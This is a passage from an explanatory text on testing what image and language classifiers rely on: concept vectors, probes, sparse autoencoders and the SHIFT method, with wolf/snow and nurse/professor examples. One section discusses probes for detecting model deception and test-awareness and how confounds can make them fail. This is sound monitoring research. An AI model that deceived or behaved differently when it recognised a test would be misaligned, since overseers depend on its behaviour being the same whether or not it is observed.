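as ε goes to zero. In words, it is the rate at which the class score rises when the activations move a tiny distance in the concept's direction. If the slopes for two units are 2 and −1 and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. The final score, called TCAV, is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive. It counts only signs, so a score of 0.9 means that the concept raises the class score for 90 percent of the pictures, perhaps by very little.

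Any set of pictures yields a vector, even if that vector is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed a misleading result in which dots seemed to matter for recognising zebras.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tests TCAV on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written across the bottom. In some training collections the word always named the object, and in others it was often wrong. Testing each network on pictures without captions showed which cue it used, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. To recognise cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, even when the caption had always been right in training. Fifty people who saw attribution maps for the same networks identified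 the more important cue only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

For this check, the experimenters could make a separate vector for each cue. They made the caption vector from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels, so the objects were no longer recognisable. Separate vectors cannot be made from data set A.

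### A wolf probe that detects snow

A "wolf" probe trained on data set A is also a "snow" probe, and the following calculation shows how badly it can mislead. Suppose only two units in a layer matter. The muzzle unit averages 1 for wolves and 0 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ground unit averages 1 for snow and 0 for grass, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Both are normally distributed around these averages, independently of each other.

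The best linear probe weights each unit by the difference between its two averages divided by its variance. That gives the muzzle unit 1/0.25 = 4 and the ground unit 1/0.0625 = 16, so the "wolf" probe computes

score = 4 × (muzzle − 0.5) + 16 × (ground − 0.5)

and reports a wolf if the score is above zero. On new photographs of wolves in snow and dogs on grass, it is right about 99 percent of the time. An average dog in snow scores −2 + 8 = 6, and the probe reports a wolf for 91 percent of such dogs. Testing it on held-out photographs from data set A would reveal nothing wrong.

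If the engineers train the probe on equal numbers of all four kinds of photograph, the ground unit's average is the same for wolves and dogs, so its weight falls to zero. The probe then relies on the muzzle unit alone and is right 84 percent of the time, regardless of the ground. This lower figure is better evidence that the layer encodes something about the animal.

A network *encodes* a feature in a layer if a probe can read it there, and *uses* the feature if changing it there would change the output. The second probe would find wolves 84 percent of the time even if this network's "wolf" output depended only on the ground unit and not on the muzzle unit.

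The sensitivity measure can detect this, but only if the concept vector has no ground component. The output's slope is 0 for the muzzle unit and, say, 1 for the ground unit. The first probe's direction, scaled to length 1, is about (0.24, 0.97), so S is 0.97 for every photograph and the TCAV score is 1, the maximum. The engineers would wrongly report that the network relies on wolves. The second probe's direction is (1, 0), which correctly gives S = 0.

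### Control tasks and entangled concepts

A probe may also succeed because it is good at learning, whatever the network has encoded. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which the same kind of probe has to learn arbitrary labels. With 512 activations and 1,000 photographs, a geometric counting argument shows that a linear probe can perfectly fit about four out of five random labellings if the activations have no special alignment. Perfect accuracy on the training photographs would then be almost no evidence of what the network encodes, so the engineers should test the probe on held-out photographs or use one with fewer weights. But a "wolf" probe that detects snow passes this control easily, because the snow is really in the pictures and the probe therefore does much better on the real labels than on random ones.

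Another control is to probe a network that cannot have learned the feature. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) did this in *ICON decomposition* with photographs of skin lesions. They trained a network to recognise melanoma and other conditions from pictures without one artefact, the outline of a microscope lens. They then probed it with new collections in which they had added the outline mostly or only to the melanoma pictures. The correlation between the outline and melanoma in these collections ranged from 0.30 to 0.94.

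The probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation, even though the network stayed the same. The lens's share of the importance that the probes assigned to 18 concepts peaked at 12 percent, more than twice an equal share. This is probably because the network's late layers encode melanoma, so a probe can detect the lens by detecting melanoma when the two nearly always appear together. The score therefore depends on the pictures used for the audit as well as on the network.

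Concept vectors had similar problems. In a second test, Rane and colleagues took a network that did rely on the lens and added a timestamp, absent from its training data, to many of the pictures with a lens. One type of concept vector gave the timestamp about 9 percent of the importance in every collection, and another gave it between 0.5 and 11 percent, depending on the collection.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such concepts entangled, and warns that the TCAV score for one will include the effect of the other. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) measures entanglement by the cosine of the angle between two concept vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the two-unit example, the wolf and snow vectors from data set A have a cosine of 1, and those from a balanced collection have a cosine of 0. For data set B, the same weighting rule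 gives a cosine of about 0.96, so its 50 conflict cases among 1,000 photographs barely separate the two vectors. A high cosine can come from the pictures or from the network itself, and the engineers can tell which only by using a balanced collection.

Rane and colleagues propose scoring all the concepts together. Their method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activations among the concepts and the outcome. If several of them could explain the same variation, ICON assigns it to the one that contributes most. It also reports how much variation none of them explains, which can show the engineers that their list of candidates is incomplete. In both tests, ICON gave a score below 1 percent to the artefact that the network had never seen. As the share of melanoma training pictures with the lens rose from 0 to 90 percent across networks, ICON's score for the lens at the output rose from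 about 0 to 43 percent.

Because these shares can be compared across layers, they also give some evidence about whether a network uses the information it encodes. Even in the clean network, the early layers encoded the lens, as expected for something visible in the picture. The clean network's later layers filtered that information out, while the network that relied on the lens kept it through to the output.

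ICON clearly improves on separate probes, but it is far from exact. On simulated pictures, where the correct shares were known, its error in two internal layers was 0.34 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best competing method in each layer. ICON was tested only on correlations up to 0.95, and it would fail on data set A because no statistical method can divide the variation between two concepts that always occur together.

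Researchers also have to think of a concept before they can test for it. In Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiments, TCAV detected reliance on the hospital tag when the experimenters tested for tags. When they tested only for ordinary clinical concepts, they could not distinguish the faulty network's scores from those of a sound one.

### The images that excite a unit most

Another way to interpret a unit is to run many pictures through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. If the engineers do this for the "wolf" unit with data set A, all the top pictures will show wolves in snow, whichever of the four rules the network follows.

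A balanced collection is of limited help. The invented classifier from the previous section gives the animal a weight of 2 and the ground a weight of 3. With 100 photographs of each kind, the ranking is as follows.

| Rank | Photographs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Wolves in snow | 5 |
| 101–200 | Dogs in snow | 1 |
| 201–300 | Wolves on grass | −1 |
| 301–400 | Dogs on grass | −5 |

The engineers usually look at the top nine or so pictures in the ranking, and these all show wolves in snow. Pictures at the very top tend to contain every relevant cue, so a unit that detects only the combination "wolf and snow" would have the same top nine, as would one that gives the animal more weight than the ground. The middle of the ranking is more informative, because there the dogs in snow come before the wolves on grass.

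Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, connects this with an old problem in the philosophy of language. A set of examples is part of a concept's extension (the things it applies to), and many concepts with different meanings include the same examples. A unit that responds to pictures of aeroplanes might represent aeroplanes or tubes with wings. TCAV has the same weakness because its users also define a concept by examples, although they can choose as many and as varied examples as they like.

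Some programs construct a picture that activates the unit as strongly as possible, instead of searching for one. As Räz notes, this requires extra constraints to make the picture look natural, and these may add features of their own, such as snow around a wolf.

Räz suggests combining several imperfect methods and trusting what they agree on. This is good advice if the methods fail for different reasons. But if the engineers compute the concept vectors, the probes and the top pictures from data set A, all three will agree on wolves in snow because they are all based on the same 1,000 photographs.

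### How well people understand what they see

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can interpret features in six vision transformers. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, participants saw a constructed picture, nine photographs that strongly activated it and heatmaps of where it was active. They then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

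| Model | Location score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The first two models learned from labelled pictures. The other four are foundation models, which serve as a basis for many tasks and learned from pictures without class labels or pictures with captions. People understood the features of all four less well than those of ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. They were most confident about DINOv2, even though it came last in both location and agreement. An engineer's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore a poor guide to whether they do.

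Earlier studies gave people an easier task. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it strongly. Colin and colleagues repeated this but replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the activation ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People were still right 60.0 percent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, when guessing would give 50 percent. Apparently they could rule out an answer by working out what the unit did not respond to. Earlier researchers had reported that the ResNet was easier to understand, with a score of 83 percent against the transformer's 80, but the order reverses after accounting for these baselines.

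Even the improved measurements would not reveal a confound that all the pictures share. If the nine photographs show wolves in snow, people may all write "wolf", and so agree perfectly, even though the detector responds to snow. The location test is more useful here, because someone who expects a wolf detector will click on the animal, while the heatmap for a snow detector will peak on the ground.

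### Detectors for language models

Researchers also train probes on the activations of language models, for example to detect whether a model is being deceptive or has recognised that it is being tested. Unlike the objects in a photograph, the properties being labelled aren't visible, but the confounds arise in the same way.

Suppose engineers collect 500 transcripts in which a model plays a dishonest trader and lies to a customer, and 500 in which it answers quiz questions honestly. A probe separates the two sets perfectly. It may have learned to detect lying, role-play, talk of money or the instruction to deceive. As with the wolves, the engineers need the two missing combinations: honest answers in role-play and lies in response to quiz questions. The following results are invented.

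| | Role-play | Quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 96% flagged | 15% flagged |
| Honest answers | 88% flagged | 3% flagged |

Lying raises the share of flagged transcripts by an average of 10 percentage points, and role-play raises it by 83. The probe mainly detects the role-play format and would miss most lies told outside a role-play.

A test-awareness probe may learn to detect benchmark style if its examples of testing come from benchmarks and its examples of ordinary use come from real conversations. Benchmark questions often have lettered options and tidy punctuation, while users make typing errors and refer to earlier messages. Engineers could rewrite real requests in the style of a benchmark, and benchmark questions in the style of a user, then check whether the probe's output depends on the style or the source. They could also train a simple classifier on the words alone. If it does as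 well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has an internal state for being tested, because the words are enough to separate the two sets of examples. A probe on an untrained copy of the model would provide a similar check.

Deception poses a further problem because it depends on what the model takes to be true. A model that says the capital of Australia is Sydney may be lying or mistaken, and the sentence is the same either way. If every lie in the training transcripts is false and every honest answer is true, a probe trained to detect lying may instead detect falsehood. To separate the two, the engineers need examples of honest mistakes, and to find those they need an independent way to establish what the model would answer when it has no reason to deceive.

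## Changing the internal states

The engineers can use a probe to learn that a layer encodes information about the ground, but not whether the "wolf" output depends on that information. To test this, they can change the activations that seem to carry it, run the rest of the network on them, and compare the new output with the old one.

The invented classifier described earlier weights the animal by 2 and the ground by 3, and answers "wolf" if the total is above zero. Suppose one of its units is 1 for a wolf and −1 for a dog, and another is 1 for snow and −1 for grass, so a photograph of a wolf in snow scores 2 + 3 = 5. If the engineers run the network on this photograph again but overwrite the ground unit with its value for a dog on grass, the score falls to 2 − 3 = −1 and the answer changes to "dog". If they overwrite the animal unit instead, the score falls to −2 + 3 = 1 and the answer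 stays "wolf".

Both photographs come from data set A, but the first change put the network into a state it would normally reach only with a wolf on grass. Interventions can therefore produce conflict cases inside a network when the engineers have no photographs of them. But because the two units have identical activations on data set A, the engineers learn that the second unit matters more than the first, not that it responds to the ground.

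### The indirect effect

Researchers call the change in output the indirect effect of the internal state. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write it in roughly this form:

IE = m(x, with a set to a′) − m(x)

Here m is the output being measured, x is the input, a is the internal state and a′ is its value for a second input. In the wolf example, the indirect effect is −6 for the ground unit and −4 for the animal unit. Marks and colleagues give the example of a language model continuing "The teacher" with "is" or "are". They take a neuron's value from a run on "The teachers", insert it into the run on "The teacher", and measure how far the model's output shifts from "is" towards "are".

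Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every state, which is too slow for a network with many thousands of them. A common approximation uses the slope of the output:

IE ≈ (slope of m with respect to a) × (a′ − a)

One backward pass gives the slopes for all the states. For the ground unit, the approximation is 3 × (−1 − 1) = −6, which is exact because the score is a weighted sum.

The approximation can be badly wrong when the output levels off. Suppose the engineers measure the probability of "wolf", and the final step turns a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). At a score of 5, the probability is 0.993, and small changes in the score barely affect it. The approximation predicts that the probability will fall by 0.04, but it actually falls by 0.72. Another version takes more computation and averages the slope at several points between a and a′. With ten points, it predicts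 a fall of 0.78. Marks and colleagues use this version because the simple one underestimates effects in the earliest layers.

If there is no suitable second input, researchers often set the state to zero, which is a form of ablation. However, the later layers may never have received zero in training, in which case the output may change merely because the state is unusual. A lack of effect can also mislead. If two units both encode the ground and the next layer uses whichever is larger, changing only one of them from 1 to −1 does not change the output, even though the network relies entirely on the ground.

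### Sparse autoencoders

Single units are often poor targets for these tests because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders try to find better targets. They rewrite a layer's list of activations x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where each v is a fixed direction of length 1, each f is the strength of that direction for the current input, b is a constant and ε is the error that remains. Researchers call the directions features. Training reduces two quantities together: the size of the error and the sum of the strengths. The second penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero for any one input.

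Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders with 64 features per activation dimension. The autoencoders failed to reconstruct between 1 and 15 percent of the variation in the activations, so Marks and colleagues treated the missing portions, called error terms, as further parts of the network. Crowdworkers found the features easier to interpret than neurons. In a test on choosing verb forms, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the features, because a single error term can contain much unexplained activity.

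### Two classifiers that agree on all the labelled data

Samuel Marks, the study's first author, has stated the wolf engineers' problem in a general form. Two classifiers give the same answer for every input in an ambiguous collection, such as data set A, but only one reaches its answers in the intended way. An investigator must find out which one will be more accurate on the full range of inputs. The investigator may examine the classifiers' internal states, but may not use any labelled input on which the two disagree.

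In the hard version, the investigator has no inputs for the task beyond the ambiguous collection. In the relaxed version, the investigator also has inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but not their correct labels. Both versions allow general data not collected for the task, such as a language model's pretraining text.

For the wolves, the hard version allows the 1,000 photographs and a general collection of pictures. The relaxed version adds unlabelled photographs of dogs in snow and wolves on grass from the pasture camera. Leaving these photographs unlabelled is artificial for wolves, since anyone can label them by looking, but the restriction matters for tasks in which people cannot tell which answer is right.

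### Nurses and professors

Marks and colleagues tested a method for the hard version on short professional biographies. Their ambiguous set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They fed these biographies to Pythia-70M, a small language model, and trained a linear classifier on its activations to tell the two professions apart. They tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its answers matched profession for 61.9 percent of the biographies and gender for 87.4 percent, so it had learned mainly the confound.

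Their method is called SHIFT, for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the indirect effect of each autoencoder feature on the classifier's accuracy, using only the ambiguous set, and keep the features with large effects. There were 67.
2. Look at each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues did this themselves, using passages from a large collection of general text, The Pile, that activated the feature most, and the words whose probability it affected most. They judged 55 features irrelevant, mostly because they concerned gender.
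3. Set those 55 features to zero.
4. If desired, train the linear classifier again on the ambiguous set with the features still switched off.

The balanced set played no part in these steps and served only to measure the results, which are percentages in the table below.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups | Conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 24.5 |
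| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 84.5 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 91.1 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with the balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 52.3 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 93.6 |

The last column, accuracy on conflict cases, equals 50 plus the profession score minus the gender score. This is because half of the balanced set consists of conflict cases (male nurses and female professors), for whom an answer that is right about profession is wrong about gender. The original classifier got about a quarter of the conflict cases right. After the removal and retraining, it got about nine in ten right, though it had seen no labelled conflict cases.

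Retraining on the same confounded biographies helped because the gender features had been turned off. While they were active, the classifier could easily lower its loss by using gender. Once they were off, little information about gender remained, so the classifier had to learn from other differences between professors and nurses. This works only if the removal is nearly complete, because training could otherwise pick up whatever trace of gender is left. Here the match with gender fell slightly after retraining, from 54.0 to 52.0 percent, so there was probably little left to use.

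The judgements in the second step were also good. When Marks and colleagues instead automatically chose the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set, accuracy for profession was the same, 88.5 percent, but accuracy in the worst group was lower, at 62.9 percent. Almost no neurons were interpretable, so nobody could carry out the second step with them, and even choosing neurons with the help of the balanced labels gave only 75.5 percent accuracy for profession.

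### Was the test too easy?

A later check, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, found that much simpler methods do nearly as well on these biographies. Ten of the 55 features are in the embedding, where the model has looked up each word but not yet combined it with others. Removing all 55 features gave 88.5 percent accuracy for profession, removing only these ten gave 85.6 percent, and removing only the other 45 gave 84 percent, so the effects of the two groups overlap heavily. Presumably many of the later gender features depend on the early ones and weaken when those are removed.

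In the same check, pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" were deleted from the biographies, and a new classifier was trained on the ambiguous set without an autoencoder. It reached 93.7 percent on activations from an early layer, about as good as SHIFT with retraining, and 86.5 percent on the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used. A classifier that used only another model's embeddings of the remaining words scored 92.7 percent, so the task hardly requires a language model.

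This greatly weakens the experiment as evidence that SHIFT would work on harder problems, though, as stated in the check, it does not make SHIFT a bad method. SHIFT may have succeeded because gender in these biographies is mostly conveyed by a few words. A commenter on the check agrees, but notes that SHIFT's list of 67 features can reveal a confound nobody had suspected, whereas a person has to suspect gender before deleting gendered words.

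### Automating the judgements

Reading 67 features by hand is slow, so Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model. For each feature, the model received five passages that activated it and five words that it made more likely, then scored how closely the feature related to gender and to each profession. The model's agreement with human labels was only moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It tended to miss real connections, which could leave gender features in the classifier or cause profession features to be removed by mistake.

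They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieved:

S = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy when trained on balanced data − accuracy before)

For the original experiment, this is (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86. Newer autoencoders made the method simpler. A newer autoencoder at a single layer of Pythia-70M gave 90 percent accuracy for profession, compared with 88 percent for older autoencoders throughout the network.

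With Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model, the classifier no longer relied mainly on gender. Its answers matched profession for 86 percent of the balanced set and gender for 64 percent, so the test of the autoencoders had to run in reverse. Removing the profession features raised the match with gender to as much as 83 percent. When the classifier trained on larger batches of biographies, its answers matched gender less than 55 percent of the time. Classifiers trained on the same confounded data therefore relied on different properties, depending on the pretrained model and the details of training.

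*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses the experiment as one of eight tests for comparing more than 200 autoencoders. Most types separated gender from profession less cleanly as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, except for a type that learns broad and narrow features together. A likely reason for the decline is that a larger autoencoder divides one concept among many narrow features, so removing 20 of them leaves more of the concept behind. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the decline persisted when different numbers of features were removed.

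Another possible cause is feature absorption. Suppose one feature represents mammals and another represents pigs. Both are active whenever there is a pig, but the sparsity penalty is smaller if one feature represents pigs and the other represents only mammals that aren't pigs. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may therefore be active for 95 percent of the words that start with S and inactive for an arbitrary 5 percent. Similarly, removing a feature called "female pronoun" could leave some female pronouns untouched, and someone who looked only at the few passages that activated it most might not notice.

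### Larger models and a cheaper search

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies SHIFT to two larger models and compares it with several other methods. The table gives the percentage of professions classified correctly on balanced data.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| SHIFT without retraining | 72.8 | 77.1 |
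| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2 | 96.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1 | 94.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1 | 95.7 |

Removing the features was much less effective in Gemma-2-2B than in Pythia-70M. It lowered the gender score from 79.5 to 51.6 percent, close to chance, so the classifier no longer used gender. But accuracy for profession rose by only about three points, and accuracy in the worst group was 43.7 percent. Perhaps the original classifier had given too little weight to the evidence about profession, or the removed features had carried some of that evidence. Retraining solved the problem, so the information about profession was still available.

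The concept bottleneck did well without removing any features. It represents each biography only by its similarity to a list of named concepts, and trains the classifier on those similarities. Somebody must choose the concepts in advance, whereas SHIFT starts with whatever features the classifier uses.

Yin and colleagues also propose a faster first step. They fit a new weighted sum of the features to the labels, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, instead of estimating each feature's effect on the classifier. People then look through the features with large weights and remove those related to gender. The new first step took 37 seconds rather than 258 on Pythia-70M, and 107 rather than 908 on Gemma-2-9B, not counting the time people spent interpreting the features. With retraining, accuracy was 95.1 percent on the smaller Gemma model and 96.9 percent on the larger one.

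However, these weights show which features predict the label, not which ones the existing classifier uses. If two features always occur together in the training data, the penalty may keep one and drop the other for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Only removing the chosen features afterwards shows whether they affect the classifier's output. The speed therefore helps someone who wants a better classifier more than someone who wants to know what the present one has learned.

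### Removing a cue inside an image classifier

Marks and colleagues credit the idea behind SHIFT to earlier vision work on CLIP, in which researchers interpreted the parts of the network that move information between image regions and switched off unwanted ones. The engineers could train a sparse autoencoder on the wolf network's activations, label the influential features by looking at pictures that activate them, and switch off any that respond to the ground.

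They might also try something more direct, since snow has a definite place in the picture: overwrite the activations at that place. Wang and Lu tested how well this works at different depths. They ran the network on each photograph and on its matched copy without a cue, such as the water behind a bird, then took the activations at the cue's location in one layer of the second run and inserted them into the first. They measured the share of the cue's effect that this removed:

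W = (z(original) − z(after the swap)) / (z(original) − z(cue removed from the picture))

Suppose the "wolf" score is 5 for a picture of a wolf in snow and 2 for the same picture without the snow. If a swap in an early layer lowers the score from 5 to 2.3, W is 2.7/3 = 0.9, so the swap removes almost all of the snow's effect. If a swap in a late layer lowers the score only to 4.7, W is 0.3/3 = 0.1.

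Wang and Lu also measured locality, the share of the difference between the two runs that is still at the cue's original location. Locality fell before W did in 80 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the network and the collection of pictures. In 86 to 93 percent of cases, W then fell to a low level and stayed there for several layers. This typically happened 57 to 66 percent of the way through the network.

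Wang and Lu found that a visual cue such as snow still influences an image classifier after they remove the cue's activations at its original place in a late layer, because other activations already carry that influence. The phrase "keep using visual cues after they are removed" in the study's subtitle refers to removing these activations, since the network cannot use snow that is missing from the photograph itself.

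Some of this follows from how the networks are built, although Wang and Lu call it counterintuitive. Many vision transformers collect information from the whole image in an extra list of activations and compute the answer from that list alone. A swap among the image regions after the last layer therefore cannot affect the answer, whatever the network relied on. The informative part of the result is how early local swaps stop affecting the answer and how much this varies between images.

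This result means that if the engineers overwrite a late layer's activations at the positions where the image showed snow, and the answer stays "wolf", they cannot conclude that the network ignores snow. They should repeat the test in earlier layers, or change the activations along a direction across the whole layer.

Wang and Lu used their measurements to build a correction that chooses a layer for each picture and replaces the cue's activations there. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group rose from 75.8 to 93.8 percent. On UrbanCars, where both the background and an accompanying object are confounded with the type of car, it rose from 47.7 to 77.3 percent. Editing the cue out of the picture gave 85.7 percent on Waterbirds and 63.8 percent on UrbanCars. But someone must mark the cue in each picture, and training the correction requires matched pictures without the cue. The correction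 can therefore reduce reliance on a cue such as snow once someone suspects it, whereas SHIFT tries to help people discover such cues in the first place.

### Does naming the features only move the question?

SHIFT determines what a classifier relies on by interpreting its features. But a feature is also an internal state, and more than one interpretation may fit it. A feature that is active for "she" and "her" might represent female pronouns, or only female pronouns that refer to a nurse. The women described in the ambiguous set are all nurses, so both interpretations fit almost equally well. Switching the feature off shows that the classifier uses it, but not which interpretation is correct. The disjunction problem therefore applies to each of the 67 features, as it did to the classifier's category.

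Removing the feature takes away the confound if the feature represents female pronouns, but if it represents pronouns that refer to nurses, removing it also takes away evidence about profession, which the classifier is supposed to use.

One reader of Marks's proposal suspected that the experiment was closer to the relaxed version of the problem than to the hard one, because the features were named using passages of general text from the Pile. The Pile presumably contains male nurses and female professors, so those passages could separate gender from profession.

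Marks replied that he expected people could name the features about as well using only biographies from the ambiguous set. They would notice, for example, that some features are active only on female pronouns. He conceded that those biographies could not strictly rule out the reading about nurses, but thought it too far-fetched to take seriously. He expects such alternatives to be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviour.

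For Pythia-70M, a better reason than oddness to dismiss the nurse reading is that the confound in the biographies had no influence on the features. The language model and the autoencoders learned from general text, and only the final linear classifier learned from the biographies. The features therefore had to be useful for predicting ordinary text, and a feature for pronouns that refer to nurses is much less likely to be useful for that than a feature for female pronouns. But this defence also depends on data wider than the biographies, because the general text shaped the features, even if nobody consults it when naming them.

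Without wider data at either stage, the method can fail completely. Suppose engineers train the wolf network from random weights on data set A, and then the autoencoder on the same 1,000 photographs. Let one activation be 1 for a wolf and 0 for a dog, and another be 1 for snow and 0 for grass. Every wolf photograph then gives (1, 1) and every dog photograph gives (0, 0). If the autoencoder has separate features for wolves and snow, it represents each wolf photograph with a strength of 1 on both, a total of 2. A single feature pointing along the diagonal reproduces the same activations with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours the single feature. The engineers would find one feature active for wolves in snow, and switching it off would remove both properties.

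If the autoencoder also sees activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the diagonal feature cannot reproduce them, so the autoencoder has to learn directions that separate the two. The pictures that produce those activations need no labels and can come from outside the task. Photographs of empty ski slopes would work for snow. This is an advantage over testing the classifier's answers, because an empty slope has no correct answer in a task about wolves and dogs, but it can still show that a feature responds to snow without a wolf.

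The engineers would then be assuming that the feature behaves the same way in photographs of ski slopes as it does in photographs of wolves in snow. Absorption is one reason it might not. They could check by changing the snow in their wolf photographs without changing the wolf, but that would create the conflict cases that the hard version forbids.

The objection is correct that naming features requires evidence or assumptions from outside the ambiguous set. Using features still helps, because they can be easier to identify than the classifier's category. Anyone can check whether a feature is active on the word "she", but no one can tell whether a classifier relies on gender from its answers for male professors and female nurses alone.

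Marks himself expects SHIFT to fail when the features are no easier to identify than the category itself. Suppose one classifier judges whether factual claims are true, while another judges whether experts believe them. The two always agree on claims that experts can reliably assess. SHIFT might find the influential features in each, but a person would then have to tell a feature for "true" from a feature for "believed by experts", and every example the person can check with confidence fits both. Old books might help separate truth from what experts believed a century ago, but not from what they believe now.

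He suggests two approaches. One is to identify a feature by the earlier features in the network that activate it and the later ones it affects, as well as by the examples that activate it. A feature for expert belief might depend on information about who holds an opinion, which a feature for truth might not need. Nobody has yet shown that this would distinguish the two in practice.

The other approach is to look for problems in which the unwanted classifier has to represent something conspicuous. Marks's example is a vault watched by cameras. One classifier detects whether the contents are safe, and the other detects whether the cameras show them as safe. He expects the second to depend on features about cameras for every input, which should be easy to notice. But a good classifier might also need such features, because if the cameras are its only evidence, it has to account for whether they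 are working.

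## Adding information that separates the target from the confound

If the tests show that the wolf network relies on snow, or don't settle what it relies on, more training on data set A won't help, because its labels fit both rules. SHIFT can sometimes remove a confound without conflict cases, if people can interpret the network's features. Otherwise the engineers need photographs of wolves on grass and dogs in snow, and how they can use those photographs depends on whether anyone has labelled them.

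### Labelled conflict cases

Researchers often test remedies on Waterbirds, the collection of birds pasted onto land or water. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the composition of its training set:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Of the 4,795 training pictures, 240 are conflict cases, so the match probability is 0.95, the same as in data set B. The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever of the four groups the classifier does worst. A classifier that detected only the background would label about 95 percent of the training pictures correctly but have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

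The simplest remedy is rebalancing. With data set B, the engineers could discard photographs until 25 of each kind remain, which leaves only 100. They could also keep everything and give each of the 50 conflict cases 19 times the weight in the loss. Either way, the ground matches the label half the time, so it carries no information about the label. But extra weight adds no new photographs of wolves on grass, and a large network can still memorise the existing 25.

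Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) concentrates on the group that the network serves worst. Instead of the average loss over all the photographs, it minimises

max over groups g of L(g)

where L(g) is the average loss in group g. The earlier snow detector, with its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, has only about twice the average loss of an equally confident wolf detector on data set B, but its loss in the worst group is about 22 times as high (2.30 against 0.105). The training program therefore has a much stronger reason to abandon the snow. The price is that somebody has to label the ground as well as the animal in every training photograph.

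Other methods are meant to find the conflict cases without such labels. CVaR DRO focuses on the pictures with the highest loss, and LfF gives more weight to pictures that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares them on Waterbirds with and without its conflict cases. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

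| Method | 95% confounded | 100% confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9 | 46.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 73.1 | 58.0 |
| LfF | 79.1 | 61.5 |

Without conflict cases, all three methods lose between 15 and 19 points. The two special methods still do better than ordinary training, but random guessing would score 50.

### Retraining only the last layer

The engineers may not need to retrain the whole network. In last-layer retraining, they keep the earlier layers as they are, give the last layer new starting weights, and train only that layer on photographs they did not use in the original training. If 512 activations feed the two outputs, they adjust about 1,000 weights. In the original version, deep feature reweighting, the new set of photographs has the same number from every group.

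Earlier work had found that last-layer retraining could help even when the held-out photographs were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Retraining gave no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out set really had the same balance of groups as the training set, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the held-out set was better balanced. Their experiments did not support their initial explanation, a difference in how networks represent familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

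The apparent exceptions turned out to balance the groups indirectly. One variant gives the two classes equal weight. In Waterbirds, this raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2 to 2.5 percent, although nobody has labelled a background. Another variant, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out picture a weight proportional to

e^(−γp)

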